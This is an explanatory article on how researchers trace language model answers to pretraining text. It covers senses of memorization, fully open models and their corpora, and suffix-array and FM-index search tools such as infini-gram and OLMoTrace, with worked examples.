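# Tracing language model answers to pretraining data with n-gram search

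## What it means to trace an answer to training text

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, called its pretraining corpus. A few research groups publish the corpus along with the model, so anyone can search it for the words of a question, the words of the model's answer, and places where the two appear together. Tracing an answer to training text means running this search and asking how far the answer depends on the text it finds.

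Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Fifty tokens came to about 25 words, on average, in the training data that Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, examined. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probability of a longer answer is the product of the steps. Suppose someone asks which river flows through Vienna, and the model's vocabulary splits the answer into "Dan" and "ube". If the model gives "Dan" a probability of 0.6 and then, with "Dan" in place, gives "ube" 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. For an answer of m tokens after a context c, the rule is

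P(t₁, …, tₘ | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₘ | c, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁).

During pretraining, a program goes through the corpus and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The model's information about Vienna comes from many small adjustments on passages that mention Vienna, and perhaps on passages about other cities and rivers, rather than from a list of facts.

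*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes one such corpus, which contains 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources. Web pages make up the largest share. The rest includes books, biomedical papers, court opinions, computer code, film subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. No person could read it all, so researchers count how often particular word sequences appear in it.

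What they count are n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The sentence "The Danube flows through Vienna" divides as follows.

| n | n-grams |
|---|---|
| 1 | The / Danube / flows / through / Vienna |
| 2 | The Danube / Danube flows / flows through / through Vienna |
| 3 | The Danube flows / Danube flows through / flows through Vienna |

A sentence of m words contains m − n + 1 n-grams, and the longer the n-grams, the fewer other sentences share them. "Vienna, the Austrian capital, lies on the Danube" conveys much the same fact as the first sentence but shares only one 2-gram with it, "the Danube". Researchers therefore also count co-occurrence, the appearance of two n-grams in the same document or text window, even if they are not adjacent. "Vienna" and "Danube" co-occur in both sentences.

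### Repeating the corpus or going beyond it

A model that answers correctly may be repeating something its corpus contains many times, or it may have worked out something the corpus does not contain. For the river question, the first explanation is plausible, since "Vienna" and "Danube" must appear together on many web pages. But if the question is how many apples a grocer has left after selling 173 of 418, the corpus may contain no text with those two numbers and the answer, 245. A model that gets it right has presumably learned something about subtraction. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) examines this distinction across trivia, exam questions on many school and university subjects, translation, and arithmetic word problems.

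A single correct answer reveals little about how the model reached it, because a repeated answer can look the same as one worked out from a general rule. Researchers usually take thousands of test items and check whether the model does better on those with more matching text in its training corpus. Even a clear pattern is ambiguous, because more text about a topic gives a model both more to repeat and more from which to learn a general rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that either could make accuracy rise with the amount of matching text. Much of the dispute over this kind of evidence concerns that ambiguity.

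### Three senses of memorization

Researchers use "memorization" for at least three different things, and results that seem to conflict sometimes only use different senses.

Verbatim memorization is the word-for-word reproduction of training text. Carlini and colleagues count a string as memorized if the model produces it exactly when it is given the words that precede the string in the training data and chooses the most likely token at each step. In their example, the training data contain a sentence with a phone number, and the model produces the correct number when prompted with the start of that sentence.

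Counterfactual memorization is the change in a model's performance on a training example when that example is missing from training. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models that trained on x) − (average accuracy on x of models that did not),

where accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them.

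Wang and colleagues introduced distributional memorization, which is measured over a whole set of test items. It is the rank correlation between the probabilities a model gives to the correct answers and the probabilities computed from counts in its pretraining corpus.

The verbatim sense works well for long passages. Carlini and colleagues asked models for fifty-token continuations of passages from the Pile, using a sample weighted towards repeated passages. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile completed about 40 percent, while a similar-sized model trained on a different dataset completed about 6 percent, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. So even at fifty tokens, some matches reflect text that is easy to predict. For one-word answers, verbatim matching is almost useless. "Danube" is in the corpus, so a model that answers "Danube" reproduces a piece of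 its training text even if it worked out the answer from a map described in words.

Testing for verbatim memorization also misses facts that a model has learned without retaining the wording. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write documents about invented events, in styles such as news articles, blogs and encyclopedia entries, so that no earlier training text could contain the facts. They then trained existing models further on a mixture in which these documents made up 5 percent, and asked questions about the events. The models got better at answering the questions, but the conditions that favored word-for-word recall were not always those that favored learning the facts. Structured lists of the facts improved the answers least, and varied documents improved them more. Some of the results suggest that the models had partly picked up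 the general character of the fictional data rather than individual facts, so the experiment does not fully isolate fact learning. It is still good evidence that a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it.

The counterfactual sense is closer to cause and effect, and for one document it is arguably the best definition available, but it is expensive to measure. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each dataset they studied, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so that roughly 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. Those models had about 112 million parameters, which is small by present standards. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put the cost of training their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, for about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. At a quarter of that price each, 400 runs would cost $275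 million.

Counterfactual memorization is also low for widely repeated text, which is the text that matters here, and a larger budget would not change that. In the news dataset of Zhang and colleagues, an old notice in capital letters scored 0.65, while two nearly identical reports on stock options scored about 0.036 each. Models trained without one of these reports still predict it well because they have seen others like it. Zhang and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to separate rare memorized details from common ones. But it means that when ten thousand pages repeat a fact, each page scores low, even though together they may account for the answer entirely.

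Distributional memorization avoids both problems. It needs one trained model and a searchable copy of the corpus, and it works on one-word answers because it compares probabilities. However, it uses "memorization" in a looser sense. A strong correlation shows that the model's confidence rises and falls with the corpus counts across many items, but not that the model stored any particular sentence or that the counted text produced any particular answer.

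### Models with published corpora

Tracing an answer to training text requires access to the corpus. Many developers let anyone download a model's parameters, or "weights", but keep the training text private. Such models are called open-weight models. A fully open model is released with its training data as well. Four families of fully open models, each with its own corpus, are central to this line of research.

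| Models | Parameters | Pretraining corpus | Tokens in corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | the Pile | 334 billion, or 207 billion without near-duplicates |
| OLMo (2024) | 1 and 7 billion | Dolma | 3 trillion |
| OLMo 2 (2024–2025) | up to 32 billion | olmo-mix-1124 | 4.6 trillion |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | Dolma 3 Mix | about 6 trillion |

The token counts are only roughly comparable because different models split text into tokens differently. EleutherAI, a research group, and its collaborators built Pythia for studies of this kind (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). Every model in the suite trains on its data in the same order, and a published tool reconstructs the contents of each training step. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), based in Seattle, built the three OLMo families.

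A corpus can differ from the text a model was trained on. One full pass through the Pile includes English Wikipedia three times and the general web pages once. The standard Pythia models stopped at about 300 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, so they may never have seen some of it, and Biderman and colleagues urge anyone who needs accurate counts to use their tool. Wang and colleagues give the Pile's size as about 207 billion tokens, the figure for the copy without near-duplicates. A phrase on a much-copied web page will have very different counts in the two versions. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released both a pool of 9 trillion source tokens and the mix of about 6 trillion that they drew from it, sometimes with repeats; phrases should be counted in the mix.

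Newer models also go through further stages after pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists another 34 billion tokens of "mid-training" text and 1.6 billion of "post-training" text, which turns the model into an assistant. These stages are small beside the 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining, but their text has a high share of the sort of material that tests ask about, and a search of the pretraining corpus alone would miss it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, chose Olmo 3 for their study of contamination, the presence of test items in training data, because they needed to know exactly what the model had been trained on.

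More fully open models have become available during 2026. In March, Ai2 introduced Olmo Hybrid, which has 7 billion parameters and a modified internal design. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from September, describes a model that has 16 billion parameters, uses 2.8 billion of them for any one token, and comes with its data mixtures. In October, a Swiss public consortium released models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that accept images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presents these models and lists every training dataset, all of which can be downloaded. The models extend an earlier release that was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. Its developers deliberately suppressed verbatim memorization during training, so a low rate of recitation in these models would be weak evidence about models in general. At the end of October,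 Feuer (2026) announced Snowball in *Post-Training in the Open*. Snowball is a 67-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens by the Marin project, which conducts its development in public.

These are exceptions. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases up to August 2026 against 24 disclosure criteria. All 14 releases they class as open source or reproducible met the criterion for replicable training data, and none of the 27 open-weight releases did. This split follows partly from their definitions, because they used access to data to help define the classes. More surprisingly, none of the 41 met the criterion on overlap between training data and test sets, although some developers publish partial figures.

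The strongest current models were trained on data that is not public. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on a widely used capability index in September 2026 were all closed, and none of sixteen notable "open" releases came with its data recipe. Fully open models trail even the open-weight ones. Feuer places Snowball nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. Much of the research on tracing answers uses Pythia models, which are far weaker than Snowball and solve fewer than 5 percent of the grade-school word problems that Wang and colleagues gave them.

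The findings come from smaller and weaker models than the ones most people use, so it would be rash to assume that they carry over unchanged. Biderman and colleagues compared models in the Pythia suite at successive points in training. They found that accuracy correlated with the frequency of the relevant terms in the corpus only in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, and only after about 45 percent of training. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models, so anyone who studied only those would have concluded that frequency hardly mattered.

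## Indexes that search trillions of words exactly

Comparing a model's answers with its pretraining corpus requires counts for thousands of phrases, and scanning several trillion tokens for each phrase would take far too long. Researchers therefore first build an index, a set of files that lets a program find where a phrase occurs without scanning the whole corpus.

The simplest index is a table of all n-grams with their counts, but it soon becomes too large. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate that the 5-grams alone would take up 28 terabytes (TB) for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Each additional length needs another table of mostly new entries. A document of 857 tokens, the average in the 5 trillion tokens they worked with, contains about 368,000 n-grams of all lengths. Together, the 6 billion documents contain at least 2 quadrillion n-grams, most of them different.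 Even at one byte per entry, the table would need some 2,000 TB.

Earlier tables stayed manageable because their makers kept n small and left out rare entries. Google's table of English web text, one of the datasets in *Handling Massive N-Gram Datasets Efficiently* (2018), stops at 5-grams and omits any that occurred fewer than 40 times. A sentence shared by 30 web pages would have a count of zero in this table. This omission seriously limits tracing, since a model may well have learned an obscure fact from 30 pages.

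### Suffix arrays

A suffix array makes it possible to count phrases of any length without listing them. A suffix here is everything from some position in a text to the end of the text, so a text has as many suffixes as symbols. The suffix array lists the starting positions of the suffixes, sorted alphabetically by suffix.

Liu and colleagues illustrate it with the string "aabaca". Numbering the letters from 0, the suffixes are "aabaca" (from position 0), "abaca" (1), "baca" (2), "aca" (3), "ca" (4) and "a" (5). Sorting them gives this order:

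| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | a |
| 1 | 0 | aabaca |
| 2 | 1 | abaca |
| 3 | 3 | aca |
| 4 | 2 | baca |
| 5 | 4 | ca |

The suffix array is the middle column: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. The right-hand column is only for the reader. A program does not store the suffixes, because it can look up each one in the original text from its starting position.

Each occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, and sorting groups the suffixes that begin with that phrase into one block of rows. The phrase's count is the position of the first row after the block minus the position of the block's first row. Binary search finds each boundary by checking the middle row, discarding the half that cannot contain the boundary, and repeating.

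To count "ab", a program first looks at row 3, which holds "aca". That comes after "ab" alphabetically, so the block cannot start later than row 3. Row 1 holds "aabaca", which comes before "ab", so the block starts after row 1. Row 2 holds "abaca", which begins with "ab", so the block starts there. A second search looks for the end of the block. Row 2 is inside the block and row 3 is past it, so the block ends just before row 3. The count is 3 − 2 = 1. For "a", the first search arrives at row 0 and the second at row 4, where "baca" is the first suffix that doesn't begin with "a". The count is 4 − 0 = 4.

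Liu and colleagues give the time for a count as O(L + log N), where L is the length of the phrase and N the length of the text. The notation describes how the time grows and ignores constant factors. The logarithm arises because each step halves the search range, so a text of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 40 steps and a text twice as long takes only one more. A plain binary search may compare up to L symbols at every step, which gives L × log N. Reaching the lower figure requires storing extra information about how much neighboring suffixes have in common. The difference hardly matters in practice, because a computer fetches data in blocks of about 4,000 bytes and compares symbols much faster than it fetches them, so the time for a count depends almost entirely on the number of fetches.

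### Infini-gram

Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built on this idea, sorts tokens instead of letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. The tokenizer of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, turns "University of Washington" into 3014, 310, 7660. It has fewer than 65,536 different tokens, so each number fits in two bytes. Each entry in the suffix array takes another five bytes, which brings the index to seven bytes per token, or about 10 TB for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The 5-gram table for a corpus of that size would take 20 bytes per token and could not count a 6-gram.

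A suffix array with five-byte entries can cover only about 500 billion tokens, because five bytes can represent only so many positions. Memory also limits an array's size, because building it means jumping around in the text, so the text has to fit in working memory. For a larger corpus, the program splits the text into parts called shards and builds an array for each. Infini-gram's *Indexing Custom Datasets* says to let a shard fill no more than 80 percent of memory. On a machine with 512 gibibytes, that is about 220 billion tokens, so the Pile, which has 383 billion tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer, needs two shards.

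To count a phrase in the whole corpus, infini-gram counts it in each shard and adds the results. It can also add counts from separate corpora if they use the same tokenizer. For example, the OLMo 2 models with 13 and 32 billion parameters share a pretraining corpus, so one large index serves both, and each model needs only a small additional index for its later training stages. Someone who removes documents from a corpus can index just those documents and subtract their counts instead of rebuilding the large index.

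Building the RedPajama index took about 48 hours on one machine with 128 processors and a tebibyte of memory. Searching it takes much less equipment, because the index stays on disk and the program reads only the entries it needs. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), a doctoral thesis on these tools, calculates the search time for an index of 12 shards. A search takes about 40 steps in each shard, and each step takes one read from the suffix array and one from the text. The total of 960 reads takes 12 milliseconds on disks that manage 80,000 reads a second.

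The measured times are close to this. In tests by Liu and colleagues, counting occurrences of a 5-token phrase took an average of 14 milliseconds in the Pile and 19 in RedPajama, and a 1,000-token phrase took just as long. Queries for the ∞-gram model, which predicts the next token from the longest matching stretch of text, were the slowest, taking up to 180 milliseconds.

A search also gives the position of every match, because the rows of the block contain the starting positions. A small extra file records where each document begins, which lets the program display the text around any match. A researcher surprised by a count can therefore read the passages behind it. Anyone can send queries to a public server or download an index and run the program locally, though downloading the RedPajama index costs more than $800 at the transfer price the developers quote.

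### Why co-occurrence counts are estimates

A suffix array gives an exact count for a single phrase, but it is less well suited to questions about facts, which usually involve two phrases, such as "Vienna" and "Danube". All matches for "Vienna" are in one block of the array and all matches for "Danube" are in another. Each block is sorted alphabetically by the text that follows the match, so the positions of the matches in the corpus are scattered. To find places where the two words are close together, the program has to list every position of both and compare them. The work grows with the number of matches, and a common word can occur hundreds of millions of times.

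Infini-gram accepts queries that combine phrases with AND and OR, such as "natural language processing OR artificial intelligence AND deep learning". It applies OR before AND, the reverse of the usual convention. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the manual for the public server, describes two default settings that limit the amount of computation. Phrases joined by AND must be no more than 100 tokens apart, and if a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the program examines a random 50,000 of them and estimates the total from those.

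Both settings can change the result considerably. The examples in infini-gram's *Python Package*, the manual for the local version, use the Pile's small validation set of 394 million tokens. "Natural language processing" and "deep learning" occur together 6 times within 100 tokens of each other and 14 times within 1,000. For "this" and "that", which are far more frequent, the sampling matters more:

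| Matches examined per word, at most | Reported co-occurrences of "this" and "that" |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (default) | 982,128 |
| 500,000 | 430,527 |
| 2,000,000 (all of them) | 480,107 |

The default estimate is twice the true figure, even though there are nearly half a million cases to find.

When two common phrases rarely occur near each other, sampling can miss every case. Suppose one phrase occurs 5 million times, another occurs 2,000 times, and the two are close together in 40 places. The program keeps 1 percent of the matches for the first phrase, so each of the 40 places has a 1 percent chance of remaining in the sample. The chance that none remains is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent, and the program then reports zero. Otherwise, it multiplies the number of remaining places by 100, so it can report 100 or 200 but never the correct count of 40. When both phrases are common, the program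 samples both lists, and a pair remains only if both of its members do. The developers warn that even simple queries such as "birds AND oil" can return zero for this reason.

The server marks such results as approximate. For two common phrases, a count of zero is weak evidence that they never occur together. Users can raise the sample size on the public server, but only to 500,000 matches. The local version has no fixed limit, so researchers with the index on their own disks can get exact co-occurrence counts if they are willing to wait.

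### Infini-gram mini and the FM-index

Storing seven bytes per token is practical for one training corpus but not for the whole web. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the storage with the FM-index, a structure that Ferragina and Manzini published in 2000 and that biologists use to search genomes. *Koala* (2023) describes an earlier tool that applied the FM-index to pretraining corpora. The FM-index discards the original text and most of the suffix array, then reconstructs the parts that a query needs.

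It does so with a rearrangement of the text called the Burrows-Wheeler transform. To build it, a program adds an end marker, written $, sorts the suffixes as before, and writes down the letter just before each one. The marker sorts before all letters, so the other suffixes each move down a row. The result for "aabaca" is shown below.

| Row | Starting position | Suffix | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
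| 0 | 6 | $ | a |
| 1 | 5 | a$ | c |
| 2 | 0 | aabaca$ | $ |
| 3 | 1 | abaca$ | a |
| 4 | 3 | aca$ | b |
| 5 | 2 | baca$ | a |
| 6 | 4 | ca$ | a |

The transform is the last column, "ac$abaa". It contains the same letters as the text in a different order, and it is reversible because the first "a" in the last column is the same letter of the text as the first "a" at the start of a suffix. The same is true of the second "a" in each list, and so on for every letter, because both lists order the copies of a letter by the text that follows them. A program can therefore go from any suffix to the one that starts a letter earlier, using only the last column and a count of how often each letter occurs.

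A search uses this property to read the phrase backwards. To count "ab", it starts with "b". Only row 5 begins with "b", and the letter before that suffix is "a", the third "a" in the last column. The third suffix that begins with "a" is "abaca", in row 3. One row remains, so the count is 1. A longer phrase takes one step per letter, and each step narrows the range of rows.

The program finds positions in a similar way. Suppose the index stores starting positions only for rows 0, 3 and 6, and the program needs to find where the suffix in row 4 begins. The letter before that suffix is "b", which leads to row 5. The letter before that is the third "a", which leads to row 3, where the stored position is 1. The program has gone back two letters, so the suffix in row 4 begins at 1 + 2 = 3.

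Infini-gram mini keeps every 32nd entry of the suffix array and every 64th entry of a reverse list that gives the row for a position. It compresses the transform by giving common characters shorter codes. The index is 0.44 times the size of the text. Storing almost no positions could shrink it to 0.26 times the size of the text, but searches would be slower.

Xu and colleagues indexed 46 TB of text: the Pile, a filtered web collection called DCLM-baseline, and three monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies large parts of the web. Indexing took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and could have taken 19 hours on 75 such machines. Liu reports that adding four more snapshots brought the total to 83 TB. The main use of the index so far has been an audit of web text for leaked test questions.

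Xu and colleagues report that infini-gram mini's index is 7 percent of the size of a standard suffix array. That array has an entry for every byte of text, whereas infini-gram's has one for every token, and a token covers nearly four bytes on average. Both engines have indexed the same 2.9 billion documents of DCLM-baseline. Their manuals list about 36 TB of files for infini-gram and 7.5 TB for infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*. Some of the 36 TB is probably information about the documents, so the actual saving over infini-gram is four- or fivefold, which can still determine whether a project can afford the disks.

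The price is speed. Liu compares the two engines on the Pile:

| Length of query | infini-gram | infini-gram mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes | 13 ms | 106 ms |
| 20 bytes | 14 ms | 182 ms |
| 100 bytes | 13 ms | 696 ms |

Infini-gram mini takes a step for every character in a query, so long queries are slow. A 1,000-byte query on DCLM-baseline takes 25 seconds. This is tolerable for looking up a few sentences, but counting a million phrases can take days. Infini-gram mini also searches for one string at a time and has no AND or OR operators, so it cannot count co-occurrences directly.

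### What's In My Big Data and Rusty-DAWG

Two other tools use different structures. What's In My Big Data, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses Elasticsearch, a general-purpose search engine. Elasticsearch keeps an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes how to build such an index for training data by dividing the text into shards that several workers index at the same time.

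An inverted index handles "birds AND oil" well because the program only has to compare two sorted lists of documents and can count the overlap exactly. Long phrases are harder, since the program must go through the lists for all their words and check the order. The search is also less literal than a suffix array's. By default, Elasticsearch ignores capital letters and most punctuation, which helps with names but not with code or formulas.

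*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Smith and Elazar, 2024) introduces Rusty-DAWG, which was built for the narrower purpose of measuring how much of a model's output consists of phrases from its corpus. This requires finding, at every token of a generated text, the length of the longest phrase that ends there and also occurs in the corpus, in this case the Pile. A suffix array would need several searches per token. Rusty-DAWG instead turns the corpus into a suffix automaton, a network of states connected by arrows. It reads the generated text once, following one arrow per token and keeping track of the longest current match, so the time depends on the length of the generated text and not on the size of the corpus. However, Xu and colleagues put the network at 29 times the size of the text it indexes.

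| Tool | Largest collection | Index size relative to text | Time per query | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | 4.6 trillion tokens | about 2 times | about 20 ms at any phrase length | counting many phrases; co-occurrence, with sampling |
| infini-gram mini | 83 TB | 0.44 times | 0.1 to 25 s for 10 to 1,000 bytes | single strings in very large collections |
| What's In My Big Data | 35 TB | about 2 times | depends on how common the words are | documents that contain several words |
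| Rusty-DAWG | 1.3 TB (the Pile) | 29 times | proportional to length of query text | longest match at every token |

Infini-gram is the natural choice for counting how often the phrases in a whole test set appear in the pretraining data, if its index fits on the available disks. It is weaker at counting co-occurrences, so a study that depends on rare pairs of common words would do better with an inverted index or with infini-gram's sampling switched off.

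### Words, tokens and characters

All of these indexes match exact units, but none of those units is quite a word. Infini-gram matches tokens, and most tokenizers give a word different tokens depending on whether it follows a space and whether it is capitalized. A query for "a" therefore counts the token for "a" after a space, not the letter "a" inside other words. That is usually what people want, but it means a search for "Danube" can miss the word after an opening bracket or quotation mark.

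The usual remedy is to search for several forms of a term at once. *Counting Clues* (2025), a study that predicts medical diagnoses from corpus counts, joins six forms of each term with OR: the original, lowercase and capitalized versions, each with and without a leading space. This recovers most of the missing matches, but not plurals or spelling variants.

Token matching can also overcount. If the tokenizer splits "Danube" into "Dan" and "ube", as in the example at the beginning, a search for the name "Dan" will count every "Danube" too, because nothing in the index marks the end of a word.

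Infini-gram mini searches bytes, so a query often matches inside longer words. A search for "oil" also counts "soil", "boil" and "toilet". Adding a space on each side excludes those but misses "oil" before a comma or full stop. Searches are case-sensitive, and the tool has no OR operator, so the user has to search for each form separately and add up the counts. However, a byte index never misses a string because of how a tokenizer split it. Byte and token indexes should give nearly the same count for a long sentence, but their counts can differ a great deal for one-word answers, which are common in tests of factual knowledge.

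The index may also use a different tokenizer from the model. Infini-gram's two-byte codes allow at most 65,535 tokens, while the tokenizer for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, has 100,278. The OLMo 2 indexes on the public server all use Llama 2's tokenizer, so they split the text differently from the models trained on it. This has little effect on the count of a whole phrase, but a researcher cannot directly compare the model's probability for a token with the index's count for the same token.

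### A table for Dolma 3

Researchers still build tables of short n-grams. *The Count* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, October 2026) released n-gram counts for the full Dolma 3 pretraining corpus, from single tokens to 6-grams, in the corpus's own tokenizer. The counts are meant to improve models rather than to trace answers. An extra input to the model summarizes which tokens most often follow the current phrase in the corpus. The paper found that an ordinary model without this input would need 46 to 89 percent more computation to predict text equally well.

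The release is useful for tracing because infini-gram's manuals list no index for Dolma 3. The full counts are a better source than the 797-gigabyte table that Magnusson and colleagues derived from them for their largest models. To make that table fit in memory, they removed 4- to 6-grams that occurred fewer than seven times, kept only contexts that occurred at least 265 times, and stored only the 32 most frequent next tokens for each context. Even the full counts don't cover phrases of seven or more tokens, or pairs of words a sentence apart. They also contain no positions, so a researcher cannot trace a surprising count back to the documents.

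## Finding a model's own phrases in its training data

The most direct use of these indexes is to search the training data for exact copies of phrases a model has written. Ai2's OLMoTrace does this for chat responses. A user asks an OLMo model a question on Ai2's public website, and a few seconds later OLMoTrace highlights phrases in the answer and lists training documents that contain them. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including text from the training stages after pretraining.

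### How OLMoTrace works

OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, first finds the maximal matching spans in a response. A span is a run of consecutive tokens, and it is a maximal match if it occurs in the training data and is not part of a longer span that also does. Each span must also start and end at whole words and not continue past a full stop or line break.

The average response in the OLMoTrace tests had 458 tokens and therefore 105,111 possible spans. OLMoTrace needs only one lookup for each of the 458 starting positions because the suffix array is sorted. From each position, it searches for the entire rest of the response. The corpus almost never contains that text, but the search still ends where the text would belong in the sorted list. Suffixes with the same opening tokens are next to each other in the list, so the longest match must be directly before or after that place. OLMoTrace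 compares the text with both neighbors and keeps the longer match.

The string "aabaca" from the previous section can serve as a small corpus. Its sorted suffixes are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". Suppose a model writes "bacab".

| Start | Rest of the response | Neighbors in the list | Longest match | Match ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter 1 | bacab | baca, ca | baca | letter 4 |
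| letter 2 | acab | aca, baca | aca | letter 4 |
| letter 3 | cab | ca, none | ca | letter 4 |
| letter 4 | ab | aabaca, abaca | ab | letter 5 |
| letter 5 | b | aca, baca | b | letter 5 |

A match that ends at the same position as one that starts earlier is part of that longer match, so the program drops "aca", "ca" and "b". This leaves "baca" and "ab" as the maximal matching spans, which overlap by one letter.

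Most spans in a real response are ordinary, uninteresting phrases. OLMoTrace therefore limits the number it keeps to 5 percent of the response's length in tokens, or 23 spans for a 458-token response. It keeps the spans with the lowest span unigram probability, the product of the frequencies of the span's tokens in the training data. A span of six common tokens that each make up 2 percent of the training data has a probability of 0.02⁶, or about 6 in 100 billion. A span of three rare tokens, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, has a probability of 1 in a quadrillion, so it ranks higher despite being shorter. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

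For each remaining span, the program retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans into one highlight and merges excerpts from the same document.

The last step ranks the documents with BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. It scores a document D by adding up a value for each word w of a query:

score(D) = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length of D / average length))

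Here f is the number of times w occurs in D, and IDF(w) is a weight that is higher for words found in fewer documents. The constants k and b are often set to about 1.5 and 0.75. With k = 1.5 and a document of average length, the fraction is 1 for a word that occurs once, 1.43 for two occurrences and 2.17 for ten, and it never reaches 2.5. This limits how much repeating one word can raise a document's score, and the length term keeps long documents from ranking higher just because they contain more words. OLMoTrace uses the user's question and the model's response as the query. It computes the weights from the retrieved documents alone, so a word that all of them contain has little effect on the ranking.

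Finding the spans and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds per response in a test with 98 conversations. To check the ranking, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the documents for relevance from 0 to 3. The top-ranked document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. A score of 2 means that a document is on the right topic but in a slightly different context or too specific, and 63 percent of the top-ranked documents scored at least 2. A human expert rated an earlier version of the system at 1.90 and 1.43, somewhat higher than GPT-4o's ratings of that version. The final figures may be slightly too high, since GPT-4o's ratings also guided the tuning. They measure whether a document is about the same subject as the conversation, not whether it influenced the answer, which would be much harder to establish.

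### A matching step in a competition problem

In one example from Liu and colleagues, the OLMo model correctly answered a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. In the problem, Jen picks four different numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four. The problem asks for the probability that all four of her numbers were drawn, given that at least two were. OLMoTrace found one line of the model's calculation, 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, verbatim in the post-training data. This line calculates the number of ways to choose four numbers out of ten.

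The match shows that this line was in the model's training data, so the model may have recalled the value 210 instead of calculating it. But the line is the usual way to write a standard calculation, so a model that calculated the value would probably produce the same characters.

The line also contributes very little to the solution because the 210 cancels, as a worked solution in Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I Problems/Problem 4* notes. Ninety draws match exactly two of Jen's numbers, 24 match three and 1 matches all four, so there are 115 winning draws. The answer is (1/210) / (115/210) = 1/115, and any other total in place of 210 would give the same result. The hard part is recognizing that the problem is about conditional probability and counting the 115 winning draws, and the highlighted line helps with neither. The model may have learned those steps from similar problems in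 different words, which an exact search cannot find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace also cannot find the source of copied code once someone renames the variables.

Liu and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true. A lack of matches can also be misread. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and found little overlap with the training data, and most of that overlap was in the reasoning around the verdict. The paper counts this as evidence against the model repeating memorized verdicts. That evidence is weak if the verdicts are only a few words long, because OLMoTrace's filter favors long and unusual spans and would discard most short verdicts even if they were all in the corpus.

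### N-gram novelty

The same kind of search can produce a single figure for a whole text. N-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in the corpus. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* illustrates it with a corpus that contains only the words "hello" and "world", and the text "lloyd":

| n | n-grams of "lloyd" | Not in the corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
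| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 |

Longer n-grams are at least as likely to be novel as shorter ones, because an n-gram that contains a novel piece is itself novel. Wang and colleagues extend the idea to pairs of phrases in translations.

Merrill, Smith and Elazar applied the measure to the Pythia models and the Pile in 2024. They had each model write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens without a prompt, and compared these with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. In the text from the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, 93 percent of 10-grams were novel, compared with 98 percent in the human text. The model's text had a higher share of novel 2-grams, at 8 percent compared with 5 percent. A high share of novel 2-grams is not necessarily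 a good sign, since a garbled sentence also contains word pairs that nobody has written before.

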